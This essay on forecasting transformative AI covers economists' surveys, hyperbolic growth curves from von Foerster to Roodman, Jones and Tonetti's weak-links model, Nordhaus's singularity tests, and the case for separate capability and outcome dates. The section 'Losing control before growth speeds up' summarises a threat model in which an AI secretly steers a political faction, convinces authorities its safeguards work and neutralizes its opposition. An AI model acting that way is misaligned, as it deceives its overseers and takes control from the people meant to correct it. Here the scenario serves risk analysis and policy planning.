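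Karger and colleagues split up the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. Each person gave a best guess for growth, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Each person did this once for the economy overall and once for rapid progress. The team fitted a bell curve to each set of forecasts and worked out what the person must believe about the other two scenarios combined. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% under rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% otherwise. The team dropped the 11% to 21% of economists' answers to each question that led to impossible results, such as a negative variance.

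They then pooled the curves and applied a standard identity. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The first term is the average spread that remains once the scenario is known. The second is the spread between the scenarios' average outcomes. The team divided each term again, into the uncertainty that individual forecasters expressed and the differences between forecasters. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares were:

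| Source of variance | Forecasters' own uncertainty | Differences between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The economists disagree more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about which level will arrive. Differences over AI's effect on growth account for 16.1% of the variance in the growth forecasts, while differences over which level will arrive account for 0.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%. Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty, not from disagreement between them.

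The calculation probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics. It treats slow and moderate AI progress as one scenario, although the economists disagreed far more about the probability of slow progress than about that of rapid progress. The middle half of them put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress disagree about technology, but the calculation counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economic effects. This is unlikely to reverse the result for 2030, because the growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart.

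The problem could matter more for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists may agree about 2030 and about how companies adopt technology, but one may expect superintelligence in 2035 while the other expects progress to stall. The method would again count this disagreement about AI progress as economic. Karger and colleagues raise a related problem, that participants may have imagined different things under the same label because each scenario combined mental work with robotics. They found that most participants whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

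In a later survey, from February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in this study had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. This is a partial check on the decomposition, which would predict that greater confidence in the technology has little effect on expectations for the economy.

The decomposition cannot show which economists are right, and its result may not apply to people with more extreme views. Few people who expect an intelligence explosion took part, and none of the scenarios included one. Cunningham could still be right about the argument between economists and the people at AI companies who expect superintelligence within a few years.

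## Dating the transformation from growth curves

The economists in that survey had to imagine a particular level of AI before they could forecast growth. Other forecasters leave out the technology. They fit a curve to centuries of population or output data, then read off the date when it becomes impossibly steep.

The most famous of these forecasts appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this equation:

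*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and *N* grows without limit.

At the start of 2026, when 0.87 of a year remained, the equation gave a population of about 205 billion. The actual population that year was about 8.3 billion, according to TVovermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*. Now that the date has passed, the equation gives no meaningful answer, because it requires raising a negative number to a fractional power.

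### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the quantity becomes. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years but never becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that the growth rate rises with population. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with the hazards of its environment. Rounding the exponent from 0.99 to 1 makes the growth rate proportional to *N* and the curve a hyperbola. Each doubling then takes half the remaining time and half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of ever-faster processors.

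More generally, suppose a quantity *X* follows

d*X*/d*t* = *a* *X*^(1+*b*)

In a model where a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to the power *b*, growth is exponential if *b* is zero. If *b* is even slightly above zero, the model has a finite-time singularity, meaning the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The time left is 1 / (*b* × the current growth rate), so a quantity growing at 2% a year has 50 years left if *b* is 1 and 100 years if *b* is 0.5. A small error in *b* can therefore move the date by decades.

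The equation gives a biologically impossible growth rate years before it gives an infinite population. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The 1960 curve passes that rate in late 2022, four years before doomsday. As in the simple model of AI research, the infinite value is a sign that the equation leaves something out, in this case human biology, and it doesn't show what happens instead.

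### How the population trend broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The curve predicted growth of only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was then growing faster than predicted. The predicted rate reached 2.1% in about 1980, and by then actual growth was certainly slower than that.

But the population stayed ahead of the forecast for years. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. For about 25 years after growth peaked, anyone who watched only the total population would have thought the forecast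 was on course.

The trend broke because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as reported in Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) ("Scientists make a frightening prediction about the end of the world"). Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that better living conditions would lead to faster population growth. In much of the world the opposite happened, and little in two thousand years of population totals suggested that it would.

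TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. His paper argued for population control, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, but the population is still growing because people live longer.

The paper gave its date a margin of error of only 5.5 years, but that margin assumes the curve has the right shape. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer, shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

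### Roodman's model of world output

Growth in world output has not slowed as much as population growth, so David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied a similar method to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which represents 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars).

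A smooth growth curve leaves out shocks such as plagues and wars. Roodman built a model in which random shocks speed up or slow down growth, and their effects carry forward. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, the fitted model gave a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way, and a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that output would never explode. That probability assumes that the model's structure is correct. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), the technical version of the work, gives the same median.

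Roodman also tested whether the model could predict each point in the series from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random. The run of high values suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past, and the run of low ones suggests that growth has since been slower than the long-term pattern implies.

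The projected date depends heavily on this recent slow growth. Roodman's smooth curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before its 2047 singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which makes *b* about 0.56. The curve implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019, but output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. With the same *b* and the actual growth rate, the singularity would come about 49 years after 2019, in the late 2060s.

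Roodman had a theoretical reason to take the curve seriously. Standard growth models keep growth steady by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. He considered what happens if people also invest part of their output in technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of everything, and in one generation it doubles its labor, capital, skills and technology. Twice the inputs, used twice as productively, make four times the output. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation all four triple and output rises ninefold, to 36.

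When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his growth model, the projected explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the economy's long-term path is unstable, and that if the historical pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI. The forecast doesn't depend on anyone's guesses about chips or algorithms, which is an advantage when experts disagree about both. But it gives forecasters no milestones to check along the way, and if growth falls short, they can't use the model to find out why.

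### When growth theory predicts an explosion

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) studied AI as the latest form of automation. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2019 paper emphasizes bottlenecks but finds that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Automating the production of goods does not by itself make growth accelerate. If machines make everything, including more machines, output is proportional to the stock of capital: *Y* = *BK*, where *B* is the productivity of capital. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate *sB* − *δ*. Jones and Tonetti assume that people invest 20% of output, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, so *B* is 0.4. Growth would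 then be 3% a year and would remain at that rate as long as *B* stayed the same.

If *B* doubled, growth would rise to 11%, and if it doubled again, to 27%. If *B* improved at a fixed rate every year, growth would keep rising without limit, but output would still be finite on every date. A finite-time singularity requires *B* to improve faster as output rises. Automating the production of ideas makes this possible, because each increase in output then pays for more machine researchers, which improve *B* further, and this loop is fastest in self-improving software.

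Jones and Tonetti combine these effects into one number, Φ. It is larger if research produces ideas more easily, if ideas do more to improve machines and workers, and if capital earns a larger share of income. In their baseline case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is

Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

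where *n* is population growth. When they match the model to the private business sector, Φ is 0.95, and with population growth of 1% a year, output per person eventually grows by 19% a year. But a Φ of 0.90 would give only 9%, and a constant population would give zero. The fall in births that spoiled the 1960 forecast could therefore also hold back this kind of growth.

### Weak links

Growth may take a long time to speed up, even if it eventually becomes very fast. Jones and Tonetti argue that "weak links", the essential tasks that machines can't yet do well, hold the economy back. In their model, production needs every task, and a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found in software development.

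Suppose AI makes some set of tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks currently account for a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this to software, about 2% of US output, and to cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
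|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ were 1 or more, the gain would be infinite in both cases. The argument therefore depends on σ staying well below 1, which is hard to verify for an economy whose machines do not exist yet.

Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations to estimate dates. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the second, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

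The first simulation also shows that growth statistics are a poor guide to the distant future. Jones and Tonetti ran it with all tasks eventually automated, with 3% of tasks never automated, and with their baseline case in between. Growth explodes in the first version and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

The measurements behind these simulations are rough. Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. They describe their figures as preliminary. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* puts growth in their fastest case at 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

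In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. But some people who are very optimistic about AI's abilities also expect slow growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable forecast.

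Charles Jones also co-wrote a much faster scenario. In the extreme case of Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. This can be consistent with weak links, which limit the total gain from automating a set of tasks but not how quickly it arrives. A one-time gain of 50% spread over three years is growth of more than 14% a year. A few years of very fast growth could therefore come from a single large gain, followed by ordinary growth.

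Weak links may also make the harm come earlier. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output but could help someone hack the financial system. A date based on growth would miss that kind of transformation.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus searches ordinary economic statistics for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defines as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He argues that this can happen only if information technology can readily replace other inputs, particularly labor (an elasticity of substitution above 1).

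He simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth took off after about 70 years. By the time it passed 20%, capital received about 80% of all income. Wages also soared, because total income grew much faster than labor's share shrank.

The simulation suggested what to look for in US data. A journal published a later version of the paper in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates some of the tests every month, and the last column gives its position on July 1, 2026.

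| Nordhaus's test | What it measures | His result | Stanford update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Whether capital can readily replace labor | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Faster productivity growth | Whether output is speeding up relative to inputs | Failed | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | How much income goes to owners rather than workers | Passed | Strong evidence |
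| Rising ratio of capital to output | Whether capital is piling up faster than output | Failed | Dropped, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Rising share of information capital | How much of the capital stock is computers, software and similar assets | Passed | Two mild results and one strong |
| Hidden productivity growth | Whether official statistics miss large gains | Failed | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

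Even the two tests that the economy passed implied that the singularity was far away. Capital's share of income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

His results were good evidence that an explosion had not begun, but weaker evidence about when one might begin, because he projected the two positive trends at their past rates, whereas under the hypothesis he was testing, such trends will suddenly steepen.

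The Stanford lab added several indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise before an explosion. Of the lab's 12 indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence, but the lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

A series that has been rising slowly for decades can be rated "strong" without speeding up, because the lab compares recent data with a simulated range centered on each indicator's trend level in 2010. This happened with capital's share of income. Growth in output and productivity, which would be the most direct evidence, remained normal.

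Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, has been more optimistic elsewhere. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. One good year does not establish a trend, and in July the lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth.

The statistics could also understate the spread of AI. When a company rents AI through a cloud subscription, national accounts record the payment as a running cost instead of an investment. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), warns that this distorts the measured role of AI capital in the industries that use it.

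### Defining AI by its effect

Forecasters can also define a technology by its effect, as with transformative AI, the target of Cotra's forecast. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Any kind of AI could qualify, including a collection of narrow systems without general intelligence. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine really thinks or has to match humans at everything.

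The disadvantage is that people have to judge what counts as comparable. Cotra made the definition more precise in a draft of her biological anchors report. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, she used the term for AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

The two definitions can give different dates. By Roodman's figures, world output grew by an average of about 2.3% a year between 1820 and 2019, so AI could change how people live as much as industrialization did without growth coming anywhere near 20%. Cotra's forecast is still a date for the technology, even though her definition refers to growth.

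Output may be a poor measure of that effect in any case. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that output is a weak guide for comparing futures with different technologies, and that people should often hope for the future with slower measured growth. He accepts that richer countries and decades are usually better to live in.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even growth in a slow takeoff would be several times faster than any in Roodman's record of the world economy. In a fast takeoff, output might still be growing by a few percent a year when the one-year doubling begins.

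Christiano's test doesn't require agreement on when AI reached human level, and it measures how much warning the economy would provide. Even growth that reaches infinity in finite time can count as slow by this test. On Roodman's smooth curve, a four-year doubling ends in 2038, more than five years before the first one-year doubling begins.

But the test cannot date the arrival of any particular AI system, and it would miss dangerous systems that have little effect on output. Its result would also come late, because on a simple hyperbola like von Foerster's, the one-year doubling begins just two years after the four-year doubling ends, and economists would need part of that time to collect the figures.

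## Reasons for keeping two dates, and reasons against

Someone who defines AI by its effect on growth gets a single date for the technology and the outcome. The alternative is to date the capability by what a system can do and the outcome by what happens to the world. The three main arguments for separate dates are that capabilities are easier to test, the two dates rest on different evidence, and they matter for different decisions.

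### What forecasters can test

A capability can have a test that anyone can apply, such as a particular score on a particular exam. When the date arrives, forecasters can learn whether they were right and improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers were giving more accurate probabilities, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

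Nobody can score forecasts of AGI this way until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

AGI is not much easier to test for than the singularity. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. Some definitions of the singularity are easier to check than AGI. Economists could use ordinary statistics to establish whether growth had passed Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year. How easily a forecast can be tested depends as much on whether its target is narrow or broad as on whether it is a technology or an outcome.

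The easiest tests may also miss important capabilities. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants thought benchmark-based definitions were a poor guide to strategic risk. They were more concerned with systems that could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. These capabilities are hard to measure with an exam.

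A vague target can still be useful for planning. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers who climb into it cannot say at which step they entered, but they were right to bring ropes for the poor visibility. Ord adds that vague concepts become much less useful close to the boundary. By his reasoning, a rough date for the singularity could help people plan decades ahead, but it could not have settled the argument over whether the singularity had arrived in July 2026.

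### Different evidence and different experts

Computer scientists typically forecast capabilities, and economists forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues rate the signals each group relies on by how consistent and independent they are. They rate trends in computing power as highly robust but give a low rating to specific dates for AGI. Forecasts of economic impact also get a low rating, because the disciplines disagree and how AI will spread is poorly understood.

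Separate dates let a forecaster express fair confidence about computing power in 2030, less about AGI and very little about the economy. A single date would hide those differences. Karger and colleagues' survey supports keeping separate dates, since the economists in it disagreed more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about which level AI would reach.

Neither computer scientists nor economists can estimate the delay between capability and outcome on their own, because it depends on what the AI can do, including whether it can help install itself, and on how companies and governments change. If computer scientists forecast only when the AI will be built, and economists assume it will spread like earlier machines, nobody has considered whether it would spread differently. Both groups therefore need to answer questions about the same system.

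### Different decisions

The two dates are most useful to people who have to act on them. Sarma and colleagues tie safety measures to capability, so governments would need to examine models before release for abilities such as helping someone design a pathogen. That requires access to the laboratories and staff who can assess what they find. For these measures, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing program too early does far less harm than meeting a dangerous capability unprepared.

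Labor policy can respond to observed changes such as job losses and falling wages, but only if governments have already started preparing on the basis of a forecast. Money for unemployment insurance, places in retraining programs and benefits that workers can take from job to job all require years of legislation and administration.

Security policy doesn't depend on capability alone either. An AI that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, or the reverse, depending on who uses it and how. Other policies hardly need a date. Sarma and colleagues, for example, would fund research, computing infrastructure and training continuously, because these take years to produce results and are expensive to stop and restart.

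They suggest signs that should make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them.

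*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes war games in which RAND found that advice changed with the definition of AGI. In six runs of one scenario, participants advising the American president first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

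Participants who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever reached it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They in effect treated the two dates as one, because they assumed the strategic advantage would arrive with AGI itself. Someone who kept the dates apart could first have asked how long the company would need to turn its system into an advantage.

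This is only suggestive. Participants seem to have used their own definitions, so those who already favored drastic action may have preferred definitions that justified it.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Policies that wait for economic evidence assume that the economy will change before it is too late to act. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argued in December 2020 that this assumption could fail. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people concerned about AI lose most of their ability to reduce its risks. In a companion essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he says this might happen years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. He expects these people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

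His argument treats faster growth and the point of no return, when human control ends, as separate effects of AI. Some set of capabilities will produce each effect after some delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets or the two delays are the same, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the effects to arrive together.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why control might go first:

- **Cost.** To automate jobs across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers. A single system that secretly directs a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day.
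- **Speed.** Faster growth requires new products, factories and robots. Politics and war can move more quickly, and Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico.
- **Weak opposition.** An AI with harmful goals might need only to persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.
- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it added little to world output.

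Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already rising by 1700 and that single-country figures would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held.

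The precedent shows that power can shift well before output does, though the conquests took about two centuries and the conquerors were people. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the precedent, and says the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years later.

One objection is that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to take control, so growth should speed up first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also have the skills for at least one route to control. The disagreement is therefore over whether persuasion, politics or war is among the 30% of tasks that are easiest to automate.

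If he is right, economic measures could be badly misleading. He imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought but is clever enough to neutralize its opposition. Because it is expensive, world economic growth accelerates gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, even though people lose control before output first doubles.

### An upheaval before the technology

Society could also change before the technology exists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold.

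The mechanism starts from an old idea in sociology, that people act on their beliefs about a situation, whether or not those beliefs are true. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, if a company lays off staff and blames AI, the public reaction depends less on the real cause than on what people think it was.

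People then organize to act on their beliefs. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose income depends on AI and an opposing bloc who have lost work or autonomy to it. Each could win over politicians and institutions. The social singularity comes when reactions to the expected technology become powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. These reactions might speed up the technology or slow it down. They might also prevent it, making the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

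A social singularity differs from the slow adoption of a technology in three ways. First, it can begin years before the capability exists, while slow adoption begins only afterwards. Second, it can change the date of the capability itself, or prevent the capability altogether, rather than only postpone its effects. Third, it could follow from a mistaken forecast, whereas adoption is slow because of real obstacles such as old factories and missing equipment. Jedlička adds that a social singularity is more than protest or regulatory delay. Hospitals adopting AI late because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes would be ordinary diffusion, but governments closing the leading laboratories because they expect superintelligence would be a social singularity.

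The historical evidence is thin. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Both groups were reacting to machines that employers already used, so they are poor precedents for an upheaval over a machine that does not exist yet. Recent hunger strikes to halt frontier AI are closer to what he has in mind, but he accepts that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also gives no date or probability and does not say how far AI development would have to change course to count.

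Forecasts affect what they predict. The chip industry adopted Moore's law as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI forecasts could have the opposite effect. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes delaying superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's early dates assume no deliberate slowdown. If those dates helped persuade governments to adopt such a plan, they would turn out to be too early.

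### When separate dates mislead

In a fast takeoff, a second date may add little. If an AI company went from automated research to superintelligence in a few weeks, and the superintelligence could take control soon afterwards, the date of automated research would also be the approximate date of the later steps.

Even then, economic effects could lag behind capabilities. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capabilities and economic effects will move closely together, while people who expect a fast one think laboratories could get far ahead of the economy.

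In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects superhuman AI before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. His median estimate is that AI would surpass the top human geniuses in most fields four years later, but he thinks it would take ten years for AI to actually do half of all knowledge-work jobs.

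A more general problem is that forecasts of the two dates are correlated. Davidson's takeoff model uses the same inputs to estimate when AGI will arrive and how quickly AI will improve on the way there. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that including the work done by earlier AI systems also brings the forecast date of AGI closer. Alexander names recursive self-improvement as a reason to expect both an early AGI and a short wait for superhuman AI, and shortages of computing power as a reason to expect both to take longer.

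Treating the two forecasts as independent can badly understate the risk that both come true. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that superhuman AI will follow within a year. If these are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. If AGI arrives early only in scenarios where AI also improves fastest, that chance could be as high as 25%.

The correlation could also be reversed for the economy. An AGI that arrived very early might take longer to spread than one that arrived in 2045, because companies, power grids and regulators would be less prepared.

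Separate dates can also encourage complacency. A minister who hears that AI will transform the economy in 2050 may decide to leave the matter to a successor, even if dangerous capabilities could arrive by 2030. Ord compares a politician who picks the most comfortable credible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also argues against waiting for better evidence, because the uncertainty will probably remain until only crude responses are possible.

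This is a fault in how people use the second date rather than a reason not to have one. A single date for the whole process would probably be late too, and it would hide the earlier danger. Acting too soon can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation can favor large companies, discourage useful research and hold back defensive uses of AI. Some measures avoid much of this dilemma. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, for example by making the systems that AI depends on more resilient.

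### Combining a capability date with a lag

A forecaster can keep the two dates separate and still connect them. The method is to give probabilities for when the capability will arrive, then probabilities for the lag that follows, and to let the lag depend on the arrival date. If *C* is the year of the capability, *L* is the lag and *T* is the year of the outcome, then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Σ P(*C* = *c*) × P(*L* ≤ *t* − *c* | *C* = *c*)

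where the sum covers every possible year *c*.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The capability is AI that can do any office job, and the outcome is AI actually doing half of all office work. The lag between them is 2, 10 or 30 years. The last three columns give the chance of each lag, in that order, under different assumptions.

| Capability arrives | Chance | Lag is independent of arrival date | Early arrival makes a short lag likelier | Early arrival makes a long lag likelier |
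|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 10%, 40%, 50% |
| 2035 | 30% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 60%, 30% | 20%, 70%, 10% |
| 2045 | 20% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 50%, 40% | 55%, 35%, 10% |
| Not this century | 20% | – | – | – |

If the lag is independent, three combinations produce the outcome by the end of 2040. The capability can arrive in 2030 with a lag of 2 years (30% × 25% = 7.5%) or 10 years (15%), or in 2035 with a lag of 2 years (7.5%). The total is 30%. The same calculation for other years gives:

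| Outcome by the end of | Independent | Early arrival, short lag | Early arrival, long lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 7.5% | 15% | 3% |
| 2040 | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| 2060 | 67.5% | 63% | 75% |
| 2099 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The three cases have the same median date for the outcome, 2047, and the same overall distribution of lags when the capability arrives. But the chance of the outcome by 2035 is five times as high in the second case as in the third. Anyone who published only the two medians, 2035 for the capability and ten years for the lag, would hide the difference that matters most to a government deciding how quickly to prepare, as well as the 20% chance that the capability does not arrive this century.

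The lag between a capability and its effects has to be estimated separately for each outcome. Suppose the same capability has a 10% chance of leading to a loss of human control within a year, and otherwise never does. The chance of losing control by the end of 2036 is then 6%, and the chance that AI will be doing half of office work by then is 7.5% in the independent case, so either could happen first.

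To account for a social singularity, a forecaster has to change the capability dates. Suppose that, if the capability has not arrived by 2030, there is a 25% chance that frightened governments will ban its development before 2035 and keep it banned for the rest of the century. The chance that the capability arrives this century then falls from 80% to 67.5%, and in the independent case the chance that AI does half of office work by 2050 falls from 50% to about 43%. The forecaster would also need a separate date for the upheaval behind the ban, because the upheaval happens before the capability arrives and the lag starts only afterward.
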